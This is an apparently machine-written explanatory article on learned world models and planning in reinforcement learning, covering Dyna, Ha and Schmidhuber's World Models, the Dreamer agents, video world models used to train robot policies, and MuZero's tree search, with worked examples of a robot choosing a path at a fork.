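# Learned world models and planning in imagination

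## What a world model is and how an agent uses one

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned function that predicts what follows an action. A robot can use one to predict where a left turn would take it before it turns, and a game-playing program can use one to compare possible moves before choosing. In the 1940s, the psychologist Kenneth Craik similarly suggested that the human mind carries a small-scale model of reality. Most work on world models is now in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving a numerical score.

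### Agents, rewards and a robot at a fork

Reinforcement learning involves an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything those actions affect. A robot's own motors and battery usually count as part of the environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The reward is a single number, and training pushes the agent to accumulate as much reward as possible. A policy is the rule or network that maps the agent's situation to an action.

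Rewards that come later usually count for less. The return from step t onwards is the discounted sum of rewards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the action at step t, and the discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Only the immediate reward counts when γ is 0, and distant rewards count almost in full when γ is close to 1. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy, so a state that gives no reward itself can still have a high value if large rewards follow it.

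Take a robot at a fork, with two steps to go and a discount of 0.9. The short way pays 1 now and 0 at the next step. The long way pays 0 now and 5 at the next step. The returns are:

- short way: 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1
- long way: 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

A robot that looks two steps ahead therefore takes the long way. This choice depends on the horizon, the number of steps the robot looks ahead. With a horizon of one step, it compares 1 against 0 and goes the other way. The exact discount matters much less, since with a two-step horizon the long way is better for any γ above 0.2.

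### What counts as a world model

A world model takes a state and an action and predicts what follows, either the next state or only the reward and value needed to choose an action. For the robot, the input "fork, long way" should produce "long corridor, reward 0", and "long corridor, go on" should produce "end, reward 5". An agent can feed the model's prediction back in with another candidate action and repeat this to get an imagined rollout, a sequence of predicted states and rewards. If the model is right, two rollouts of two steps each are enough to get the figures 1 and 4.5.

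An agent can rarely observe the whole state of its environment. A camera in a corridor, for example, can't show what is around the corner. Many systems therefore compress what the agent has seen and done into a latent state, an internal list of numbers that summarises the situation, and predict the next latent state instead of the next image. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing the latent state with the state of the environment. The environment's state exists whether or not anyone models it, and the latent state the agent constructs need not match it one to one.

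The term "world model" is also used more loosely. According to *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), it often means a learned transition function and reward predictor within reinforcement learning, but elsewhere it has come to mean almost any general-purpose simulator. Zhu defines it more broadly still, to include any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. That definition suits an introduction to a whole field but is too broad for questions about planning, because a network can represent a great deal about a place without being able to predict what would happen if a robot turned left instead of right. Planning needs that prediction, and the narrower definition requires it.

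A policy maps a situation to an action, whereas a world model maps a situation and an action to a consequence. The policy gives the probability that the robot takes the long way, and the world model gives the probability that it sees a corridor if it does. Multiplying the two gives the probability that both happen. An agent can have either a policy or a world model without the other. For example, a robot that has copied human drivers may always take the long way without predicting what is down there.

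A hand-written simulator computes the same mapping as a world model, but a programmer has worked out its rules, so its errors come from the programmer's mistakes and simplifications. A learned model generalises from data and is least reliable where the data are scarce. Researchers accept that risk partly because good simulators are hard to write. Zhu mentions scenes with many different objects, physical contact and people as difficult cases.

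Video generators are harder to classify. Suppose someone trains one on recordings of 100 robots at the fork, 80 of which took the short way. Given a picture of the fork, the generator will continue with the short way about four times in five, whatever this particular robot is about to do. It has learned what usually happens, but it has no input for specifying an action, so the robot can't use it to predict what taking the long way would lead to. Zhu likewise notes that a predictor that takes no actions averages over the behaviour in its data. Zidan and colleagues report a debate over whether Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is a genuine world model. On the definition used here, it is one only if it accepts an action and predicts what that action leads to, however realistic its footage. Researchers can sometimes connect a video generator to actions afterwards, for example by training a second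 network to infer which action links two successive frames. Google DeepMind's Genie learns its own stand-ins for actions from unlabelled video, though Zhu notes that tying these to commands a machine can execute remains a problem.

A chess engine has a model but not a world model, because its programmers supply the rules and it does not learn them. It uses the rules to compute exactly which position follows any move, and it looks ahead by doing this repeatedly. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as reversible access to the dynamics of the environment, "known or learned". The engine meets this definition because it can go back to the same position and try another move. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, also has a model but not a world model. It learns a policy and a value function, but it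 searches with rules that its programmers wrote. DeepMind's later MuZero learns a model in place of those rules. An engine that learned from past games how a certain opponent tends to reply would have part of a world model, because the opponent belongs to the environment and the rules do not fix the reply.

### Learning with and without a model

A model-free agent learns a policy or a set of values directly from what has happened to it. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, which brings a reward r and a next state s′, the method moves the estimate towards

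r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state.

The fork example shows where this is slow. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and each update completely replaces the old figure. On its first trip, the robot takes the short way, and the estimate for "fork, short way" becomes 1. On its second trip, it tries the long way. The first step gives a reward of 0 and leads to a corridor whose estimate is still 0, so "fork, long way" stays at 0. On the next step the robot collects 5, and the corridor's estimate rises to 5. On its third trip, the robot compares 1 with 0 at the fork and takes the short way, although it has already found the larger reward. The estimate for "fork, long way" will rise to 4.5 only after the robot really takes the long way again, by chance or as deliberate exploration. Some model-free methods shorten this delay by passing a reward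 back over several steps at once.

A Q-value also predicts what follows an action, but it is not a world model because it cannot be run forward. It reduces the whole future to one number, leaving no state to which a next action could apply. Even a world model that predicts only rewards and values produces an internal state that it uses to make its next prediction.

A model-based agent uses a model of its environment, and a world model is one the agent has learned from experience. After two trips, the robot's model records that the long way leads to the corridor and that the reward there is 5. The robot can use these facts in two ways.

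With decision-time planning, the agent runs the model when it has to choose an action. The robot stops at the fork, rolls out each way, gets 1 and 4.5, and turns into the long way. Usually such an agent carries out only the first action of its best plan and then plans again from what it now observes, which keeps prediction errors from building up unchecked. Engineers call this model predictive control. Planning takes time at every decision, and that time grows quickly with the horizon. Four possible actions over ten steps make more than a million sequences, so practical planners examine only some of them.

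An agent that learns in imagination trains its policy on imagined rollouts and later uses that policy to act without running the model forward. This suits machines that must react quickly, and the Dreamer family of agents learns this way. The policy depends on which situations the imagined rollouts covered and how accurate the model was during training.

The meaning of "model-based reinforcement learning" also varies. Moerland and colleagues reserve the term for methods that use a model and also store a general solution, meaning a policy or value function for all states. This excludes an agent that plans over a learned model and discards each plan. Zhu and many others include both kinds of method.

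### Dyna

Learning in imagination took its general form in Dyna, which Richard Sutton developed at GTE Laboratories around 1990. The abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) describes execution as fully reactive, with no planning between perception and action. The agent still plans, but as extra practice inside the model. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* sets out the basic loop for one version of the architecture.

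1. Decide whether the next experience will be real or hypothetical.
2. Pick a state. For a real experience this is the current state.
3. Let the policy choose an action.
4. Obtain the next state and the reward, from the world if the experience is real and from the world model if it is hypothetical.
5. After a real experience, update the world model.
6. Move the estimated value of the starting state towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
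7. Make the action more likely if the result was better than the estimate, and less likely if it was worse.
8. Start again.

Steps 6 and 7 are the same for real and simulated experience. Planning in Dyna means applying the learning rule to transitions the model generates.

Sutton also describes Dyna-Q, which uses Q-learning for the updates and solves the robot's problem at the fork. After the two real trips, the robot practises "fork, long way" once in its model. The model returns a reward of 0 and the corridor as the next state. The corridor already has an estimate of 5, so the estimate for the long way at the fork becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The robot then takes the long way on its third visit, because one hypothetical step has replaced another real trip.

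Sutton tested the original version in a maze of 6 by 9 squares with barriers, where the only reward came from reaching the goal. He gave the system 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps for every real one and averaged the results over 100 runs. With 100, it had generally found the best path and was following it by the fourth trip from start to goal. With none, it improved far more slowly. Halfway through the second trip, the system without planning had learned only the last step before the goal, while the system with 100 hypothetical steps had built up a policy that would extend almost back to the start by the end of that trip. The faster learner needed less real experience but performed about a hundred times as many updates per real step. That is often worthwhile for a robot that wears out its gears or breaks things while it learns. Sutton acknowledged that the maze was an easy case, because it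 was small enough for a table to hold every state and the system always knew exactly where it was.

He also changed the maze after the systems had learned it, this time with ten hypothetical steps per real one. In one experiment he closed a short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one elsewhere. The original version almost stopped earning rewards, while Dyna-Q found the new route after about 800 steps. In another he left the known path open and added a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only Dyna-Q+, a variant that adds a bonus for actions the agent has not tried for a long time, found it. Without the bonus, the agent kept practising in a model that contained no shortcut, so it had no reason to look for one. Repeated checking wasted some steps, so Dyna-Q+ earned slightly less than it might have while the maze stayed the same.

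Sutton credits Paul Werbos with the general idea of building systems like Dyna on approximate dynamic programming, and lists several earlier programs that added a world model to a reinforcement learner. Moerland and colleagues trace the underlying principles to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1960s. Sutton's contribution was to use one loop and one update rule for both learning and planning, and to show that this still worked when the model was incomplete and sometimes wrong.

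Agents of this kind raise the questions of whether running a model forward is a form of thinking and how errors in the model change what an agent does and seems to want. Answering these questions requires knowing how current systems build and use their models, and what tests of those systems have found.

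## Learning to act inside a learned simulator: World Models and Dreamer

Dyna learned from imagined experience in a maze small enough for a table to hold every state. An agent with a camera can't use such a table, because even a 64-by-64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers and the agent will rarely receive exactly the same image twice. Later systems therefore let the policy practise on predicted latent states.

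### World Models

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent of this kind from three neural networks. Zidan and colleagues credit them with reviving the idea of world models in the deep learning era.

The first network is an image encoder. It reduces each video frame to a short list of numbers z (32 in the car-racing experiment), and it is trained to keep the information a decoder needs to redraw the frame.

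The second is a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state h from one step to the next as a memory. It takes the current z, the action a and the hidden state, and predicts a probability distribution over the next z:

P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

The distribution is a mixture of several bell curves because many events in a game have more than one possible outcome. For example, a monster may or may not fire. A single best guess would fall somewhere between these two outcomes, but a mixture can give each its own probability.

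The third network, the controller, is the policy. It is a single linear formula, aₜ = W[zₜ hₜ] + b, and for car racing it has 867 parameters, compared with about 4.3 million in the encoder and about 420,000 in the recurrent network. Ha and Schmidhuber kept the controller this small so that they could train it with an evolution strategy, which tries many variants and shifts towards those with the highest total score.

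The car-racing game generates a new track for each trial and rewards the driver for covering it quickly. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of random driving, trained the encoder on the frames, and then trained the recurrent network on the encoded frames and the actions. Neither network received any information about reward. They then evolved the controller in the game itself. It scored 906 ± 21 over 100 random tracks. A score of 900 counts as solving the game, and the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard scored 838 ± 11. A controller that received only z, without the recurrent network's hidden state, wobbled, missed sharp corners and scored 632 ± 251. Adding a layer to this controller raised its score to 788 ± 141.

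The driving controller was trained in the real game and used the model's hidden state as an extra input, without ever running the model forward, although this result is often described as a success for imagination. A network that has to predict the next frame must keep track of things one still image can't show, such as how fast the car is moving, and those are useful for steering. Adding the hidden state also gave the controller nine times as many inputs as z alone, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

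A second experiment did train the controller entirely inside the model. In a shooting game where the player must dodge fireballs, the recurrent network also learned to predict the player's death, so the controller could practise staying alive in predicted latent states. The controller then survived for about 1,100 time steps in the real game, which counts as solved at 750. In early trials, however, it had found movements that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all.

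Both games were simple enough for the model to learn from recordings of random play. In a harder environment, an agent has to act fairly well before it can reach most of what the model has to learn. For such cases, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating the cycle, using the improved controller to collect new data for the model, and Dreamer runs this cycle continuously.

### The world model in Dreamer 1 to 3

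Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed Dreamer over four generations since 2019. The first could handle only continuous actions, such as the forces on a simulated limb, and the second surpassed human performance on Atari games. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) presented the third, which runs on very different tasks without retuning. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.

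Dreamer 3 stores what it experiences in a memory of up to five million steps and trains on short sequences from it while it continues to act. Its latent state has a deterministic part h and a random part z:

- hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), when there is an image xₜ
- ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ), when there is none

The deterministic part carries information forward from all earlier steps. The random part represents what those steps don't determine, such as what is behind a door. When the agent acts in the real environment, the encoder q computes z from the new image. An imagined rollout has no new images, so the predictor p predicts z from h alone. Other small networks use h and z to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the image.

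Three losses train this model together:

- The prediction loss measures how badly the model reproduces the image, the reward and the continuation signal.
- The dynamics loss moves the predictor's guess towards what the encoder found once the image arrived.
- The representation loss moves the encoder's output towards what the predictor can guess.

The dynamics and representation losses both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They adjust different networks, and the representation loss has a tenth of the weight of the dynamics loss. If its weight were too high, the encoder could make prediction trivially easy by leaving out most of the image. For the same reason, both losses stop affecting training once the divergence falls below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits.

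Hafner and colleagues found that Dreamer's performance on 14 tasks depended mainly on learning to reconstruct its inputs, and less on the reward and value signals. Much of what the model learns about an environment therefore doesn't depend on the task, which is one reason to hope that video without rewards could help train it.

### Practising on imagined rollouts

The policy in Dreamer is a network called the actor. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each latent state under the current actor. Each practice run starts from a latent state in the agent's actual experience. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state and reward, and this repeats for a fixed number of steps. The preprint gives 16 steps in its text and 15 in its table of settings. Practice runs take little computation because the model doesn't need to generate images.

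A rollout this short leaves out most of what the actor needs to care about. Minecraft runs at 20 steps per second, so 16 steps cover 0.8 seconds of play, while an experienced human player needs about 20 minutes to get a diamond. With Dreamer's discount of 0.997, a reward just past the end of the rollout still counts for about 95% of its value. The critic has to account for everything beyond that point. Dreamer combines its estimates with the imagined rewards in the λ-return, which it computes backwards from the last step T:

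- R_T = v_T
- Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, γ is the discount, and c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. (The preprint writes the value term with index t. If rₜ is the reward for the action at step t, that term refers to the state that follows.) λ controls how much to rely on the rest of the rollout instead of the critic's immediate estimate. Dreamer 3 sets it to 0.95.

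Suppose the last imagined step brings a reward of 1 and leads to a state that the critic values at 10. The λ-return for that step is 1 + 0.997 × 10 = 10.97. The previous step brought no reward and led to a state that the critic valued at 8, so its λ-return is 0.997 × (0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 10.97), or about 10.79. If the critic valued the starting state at 7, the return exceeded its estimate by 3.79, so training makes the chosen action more likely and raises the estimate. If the return is lower than the estimate, training makes the action less likely.

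Several adjustments let Dreamer 3 use the same settings for games with rewards of 1 and games with rewards in the thousands. It divides large returns by their usual range before updating the actor, and adds a small bonus for varied actions so that the actor keeps exploring. It compresses large numbers with a logarithm that also works for negative values. The reward predictor and the critic start with an output of zero, because random starting values can produce large imagined rewards and delay learning.

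Whenever Dreamer acts in the real environment, during or after training, it samples an action directly from the actor "without lookahead planning". The world model's encoder and recurrent network still run, because they turn each new image into a latent state, but the model doesn't generate future states or compare alternatives. The imagined rollouts affect the action only through the actor's weights, which were trained on them earlier.

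### What Dreamer 3 achieved

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 3 with a single configuration on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes, simulated robot control and Minecraft. It outperformed PPO, a widely used model-free method, in every group. On the maze tasks it outperformed two specialised agents that had ten times as much experience. Its overall score on 57 Atari games was higher than that of DeepMind's MuZero, which searches ahead when it acts, though MuZero did better on some individual games, such as *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it scored 51,310 to Dreamer's 24,079. On an Atari test that allows only two hours of play, EfficientZero, another agent that searches ahead, had the best published score, though it used a different procedure for resetting levels. Larger versions of Dreamer scored higher and needed less experience to reach a given score.

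Dreamer's Minecraft result attracted the most attention. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to collect stone for a better one, and work up to iron tools, in a world that is different every time. Dreamer started with no human examples and received a reward when it first obtained each of 12 items along the way. After 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, it obtained a diamond in 0.4% of episodes. All ten trained agents found at least one diamond, and none of the other methods in the comparison found any.

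These two figures describe the same agents. An episode lasts at most 36,000 steps, so each agent played at least 2,700 episodes. Over that many, an agent would be likely to find a diamond at least once even with a success rate well below 1%. The agents could find diamonds, but not reliably. The interface also made the task easier by giving the agent its inventory as numbers, letting it craft an item with a single command, and making blocks easier to break.

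### Dreamer 4: a larger model and no real practice

Dreamer 3 has to act in the real environment before it can act well. This does little harm in a game but can damage a robot or its surroundings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) removed this requirement with Dreamer 4, which learns only from recordings of other players and acts in the real game only after training.

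Dreamer 3's recurrent model is fast but hard to scale to varied video, so Dreamer 4 replaces it with two transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The first is a 400-million-parameter tokenizer that divides each Minecraft frame into 960 patches and compresses them into 256 tokens of 32 numbers each. During training, it often has to reconstruct a frame with some of its patches missing, sometimes as many as 90%. Hafner and colleagues found that this training made objects more spatially consistent in the videos the model later generated.

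The second transformer, with 1.6 billion parameters, is the dynamics model. It takes the tokens of past frames and the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and generates the tokens of the next frame by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Most diffusion models need 64 or more steps per image, which is too slow for large-scale practice. Dreamer 4 uses only four, because the network also learns during training to cover in one large step the distance it would otherwise cover in two steps half the size.

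A diffusion network can learn to output either the clean frame or the difference between the clean frame and the noise. The difference is the usual choice and works well when the network generates a whole video at once. But because the difference includes the noise, the network has to produce a lot of fine, irregular detail, and small errors in that detail go back into the model with each new frame and accumulate. Dreamer 4 predicts the clean frame instead because it is more regular.

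Hafner and colleagues measured the effect on 20-second videos with the Fréchet Video Distance, which statistically compares generated clips with real ones and is lower for better videos. Changing only the network's output barely lowered the score, from 329 to 326. When they also measured the training error on the clean frame, the score fell to 151. The complete model scored 57, and the same architecture scored 124 when it predicted differences instead.

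Training has three phases:

1. The tokenizer and then the dynamics model learn from the recorded video and actions.
2. The dynamics model gains extra inputs for a task, such as "mine iron ore", and extra outputs for actions and rewards. It learns to copy what players did in recordings where they completed the task. The result is a cloned policy.
3. The transformer is frozen, and only the policy and a new value output continue to learn. They practise on imagined rollouts that start from moments in the recordings, with the same λ-return as in Dreamer 3.

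One network therefore contains both the world model and the policy. Dreamer 4 comes close to Zhu's description of the two as different predictions from a single joint distribution over actions and future observations. It still separates them by letting the task influence the policy but withholding it from the part of the network that predicts the next frame. Otherwise the model could learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to mine them, whatever the player does.

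### Two guards against optimistic imagining

An agent that keeps acting in the real environment will eventually find out that an imagined reward doesn't exist. Dreamer 4 has no such check during training, so if its model overestimates how well an action will turn out, the policy will learn to take that action increasingly often. Hafner and colleagues use two measures to limit this.

The first is a penalty in phase three for moving away from the cloned policy. The training loss for the policy π is:

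½ · (mean of ln π(a|s) over disappointing states) − ½ · (mean of ln π(a|s) over good states) + 0.3 · (mean of KL[π ‖ π_clone])

"Good" here means that the λ-return was at least as high as the value estimate. The first two terms make good actions more likely and the others less likely, regardless of how far the return was from the estimate. The last term rises steeply when the policy favours something that human players hardly ever did. With two possible actions, raising the probability of one from 20% to 40% gives a divergence of about 0.1, while raising it from 0.1% to 50% gives about 2.8. The model has also seen rare actions least often, so the penalty is highest where its predictions are likely to be poor. Other methods instead penalise the policy wherever the model is uncertain.

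The second guard is to train the dynamics model on data that includes failures. In phase two, half of each training batch is drawn at random from the recordings, and the other half consists of sequences in which a player completed one of the tasks. The policy copies only the successful sequences, while the dynamics model learns only from the random ones. Suppose that players who attack a monster with a wooden sword win half the time. A dynamics model trained only on the successful fights would predict a win every time, and a policy trained inside it would learn to attack whatever the real odds.

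Both measures are plausible, but their separate effects are unknown, because none of the agents in the published comparison drops just one of them.

### The offline diamond test

Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play by paid players. Hafner and colleagues tested each agent for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. The agents saw only the screen and used an ordinary mouse and keyboard. The alternatives to Dreamer 4 in this table all learned by cloning human play. VPT is an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from 270,000 hours of online video, and Gemma 3 is Google's open model for text and images.

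| Share of episodes (%) | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from scratch | 53.8 | 26.5 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 46.3 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from the world model | 89.4 | 62.9 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 66.7 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 reached every item up to the stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes. It was the first agent to learn to get diamonds from recordings alone, and it did so in 0.7% of episodes, or seven out of 1,000. With so few successes, the measured rate could easily have been half or double that.

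The last two rows show the same agent before and after phase three, which isolates the effect of imagination. For the iron pickaxe, practice inside the model raised the success rate from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time of successful runs from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. The early items left little room for improvement, and the rate fell slightly for some of them. Most of the gain over cloning from scratch came before phase three, from the pretrained world model. Learning to predict video had given the network features that helped it copy human players.

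During the test, the agent also followed a fixed list of 25 instructions it had been given, beginning with ten logs and ending with the diamond. A version of the world-model clone without task instructions made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes, compared with 16.9% for the version with them. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn to carry out each stage from recordings and imagined practice, but not that it can discover the stages itself. Hafner and colleagues list the automatic discovery of such goals as future work. The difference between the 0.7% here and Dreamer 3's 0.4% doesn't measure progress, because Dreamer 3 had no human data or instruction list, played shorter episodes and used simpler controls.

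### Playing inside the model

A policy's score is only indirect evidence about the model it trained in. Hafner and colleagues tested the model directly by letting a person play inside it. The player received a starting image and a task, such as digging a pit, building a wall or riding a boat, and the model generated every frame after that. The test is demanding because the player can do things in an order that never occurs in the recordings.

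The player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4, five in a large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, and none in two smaller models. In Oasis, when a player placed a few blocks, an entire structure they hadn't built soon appeared. Oasis had learned what usually follows a few blocks, and the picture drifted towards that regardless of the player's actions.

Dreamer 4 can take into account only the last 9.6 seconds of play, though earlier models were limited to 0.8 to 1.6 seconds. If the player turns away from a house for longer than that and then looks back, the model generates the view without any record of the house. Items in the inventory also sometimes blur or change. Reaching a diamond takes 20 minutes in the game, so the model is useful for practicing short stretches of play but can't replace the game itself.

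The same work addresses a problem with video generators, which learn from footage that rarely includes a record of the actions. Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied actions for only 100 of them. By one measure of image accuracy, the model gained 85% of the improvement that supplying all the actions would have brought, and by another it gained all of it. When the actions came only from the game's normal landscape, what the model learned about them still carried over reasonably well to the game's underworld of lava and red rock, which it had seen only in video without actions. This suggests a world model could learn mostly from ordinary video and need only a little data to connect it to a particular body or controller.

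### Training in general video world models

Each of Dreamer's models covers one environment, whereas Google DeepMind's Genie models are meant to cover any environment a user can describe. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025), an overview of the field, traces their development from Genie 1, which generates controllable two-dimensional scenes, to Genie 3, which turns a text description into a world that stays coherent for minutes at 24 frames per second.

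*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built from Google's Gemini model that plays three-dimensional games by mouse and keyboard. In a small experiment, the team let it practise in city scenes from Genie 3, mostly on finding objects. Gemini rated each attempt from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the rated attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all of the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

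The team calls this a preliminary demonstration. Genie 3 also generated the test landscapes, and a Gemini-based rater scored the results, so the experiment can't show whether the agent improved outside the model. The focus on finding objects fits what Genie 3 can simulate. According to Hafner and colleagues, Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, so they couldn't compare it with Dreamer 4 in Minecraft.

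Robots offer a stricter test, because a policy can practise in a video model and then be tested on real objects. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The policy practised in a video world model for up to 40 steps at a time, and GPT-4o judged from the generated video whether the task had succeeded. The researchers then ran the policy 50 times on each of four tasks with a real robot arm. The table also includes the policy before practice, a policy that imitated successful rollouts from the same video model, and one that practised in a hand-written simulator.

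| Success on the real robot (%) | Before practice | Imitating imagined successes | Hand-written simulator | Video world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 30 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| Eggplant into the sink | 4 | 10 | 32 | 72 |
| Eggplant into the basket | 8 | 17 | 40 | 78 |

The average rose from about 29% to about 68%, nearly all of it from the two eggplant tasks. The policy trained in the hand-written simulator averaged 45%, even though it had practised on copies of these tasks and the other policy had not. The imitating policy barely improved. Its training data came from the same model, so the gain seems to depend on reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from failed attempts as well as successes. Unlike Dreamer 4, this system had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

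*Achieve What You Imagined* (September 2026), a robot study, found a gain of similar size. Reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%, while the best competing policy reached 61.4%. Success at picking up a cup rose from 33.3% to 83.3%, but a task with a toy duck started at 95% and had little room to improve.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, are more cautious about existing video models. Most of these models learn from demonstrations, which contain few failures, and they handle fine details of contact between objects poorly. Dreamer 4's random recordings are meant to fill the same kind of gap. Guo and colleagues first ran their policy on a real robot and used those attempts, including the failed ones, to correct the video model. They then used the corrected model to generate extra practice data. Success on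 the real robot rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy, and they attribute 11.6 of those points to the generated data.

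## Searching ahead with a model that predicts only rewards and values: MuZero

Dreamer and the video models use much of their capacity to predict images, including details that don't affect what the agent should do. A model built for planning can leave those details out. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, whose world model predicts only rewards, values and a policy. Unlike Dreamer, MuZero also plans when choosing an action.

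### The three functions

MuZero has three networks, which it trains together:

- The representation function h turns recent observations into a latent state, s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). For Atari games it receives the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them.
- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a candidate action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state: rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).
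- The prediction function f takes a latent state and predicts a policy and a value: pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ).

Researchers call the policy from f the policy prior, because the search starts from it and can overrule it.

MuZero has no decoder. Nothing in its training requires that anyone could recover a chess position from the latent state, or that the latent state after an imagined move should match the one h would produce from the real position after that move. (Whether such a latent state represents the position at all is a separate question.)

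MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, uses the programmed rules of the game to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of a game. MuZero's search uses the learned model for all three, except that it still receives the list of legal moves for the real current position. Deeper in the search it has no such list, but the networks quickly learn to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in the games they train on. The search can also run past the end of a game, where the model should keep predicting the same value.

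### One decision, step by step

MuZero chooses actions with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one path at a time. The root of the tree is the latent state of the present situation, and each branch is a candidate action. One pass through the following steps is a simulation:

1. **Select.** Starting at the root, follow the action with the highest score until the path reaches an action the search has not tried.
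2. **Expand.** Run g on that action to get a reward and a new latent state, and run f on the new state to get its policy and value.
3. **Back up.** Work out the return for each action along the path, using the predicted rewards and the value at the end, and include it in that action's average.

The score of action a in latent state s is:

Q̄(s, a) + P(s, a) × c × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q̄ is the action's average return so far, rescaled so that the lowest average in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. Untried actions start with an average of 0. P is the action's probability under the policy prior, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken the action, and N(s) is the sum of those counts over all actions in s. The factor c starts at 1.25 and rises slowly with the number of visits, reaching about 1.29 after 800. The first term favours actions with high average returns, while the second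 favours actions that have a high prior probability and few visits. The second term shrinks as visits to an action accumulate.

The robot at the fork can serve as an example, with the usual discount of 0.9 and invented numbers for the model's outputs. The prior gives the short way 60% and the long way 40%. The model correctly predicts a reward of 1 for the short way and nothing afterwards. For the long way, it predicts a reward of 0 and a corridor with a value of 3. That value is too low, because the corridor leads to a reward of 5, which the model predicts if the search goes one step further.

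| Simulation | Score, long way | Score, short way | Path in the model | Return from the fork | New average for the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | long way | 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | long way, go on | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.06 | short way | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 0.85 | long way, go on, past the end | 4.5 | 3.9 |

In the first simulation N(s) is 0, so both scores are 0 and the robot needs a rule for breaking the tie, which here picks the long way. By the third simulation the long way has two visits and the short way none, and the short way's higher prior is enough for the robot to try it. That returns only 1, and the fourth simulation goes back to the long way. To check one of the figures, the highest average in the tree before the third simulation is 5, for going on from the corridor, so the long way's average of 3.6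 rescales to 0.72. Its score is then 0.72 + 0.4 × 1.25 × √2 / 3, or about 0.96.

After four simulations the search has taken the long way three times and the short way once. To choose an action, MuZero uses these visit counts and ignores the averages. A single overestimate can give an action a high average, but an action collects many visits only if its score stays high as the search revisits it. In Atari games MuZero picks each action with a probability proportional to N(s, a)^(1/T), where the temperature T is 1 early in training and falls to 0.25. With counts of 3 and 1, the robot takes the long way 75% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 99% of the time at 0.25. It then carries out the action, encodes the new observation, and searches again from there.

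The search raised the preference for the long way from 40% to 75%, because looking one step further corrected the low value for the corridor. The first estimate of 2.7 still pulls the average down to 3.9, but it would have little effect on the average with 50 simulations.

### Training on the results of the search

MuZero stores its episodes together with the visit counts from each search. For training it picks a moment from a stored episode, encodes the observations up to that moment, and runs the model forward for five steps using the actions the agent really took. At each step k it compares the model's three predictions with three targets:

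L = Σₖ [ℓ_reward(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓ_value(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓ_policy(πₖ, pₖ)] + w‖θ‖²

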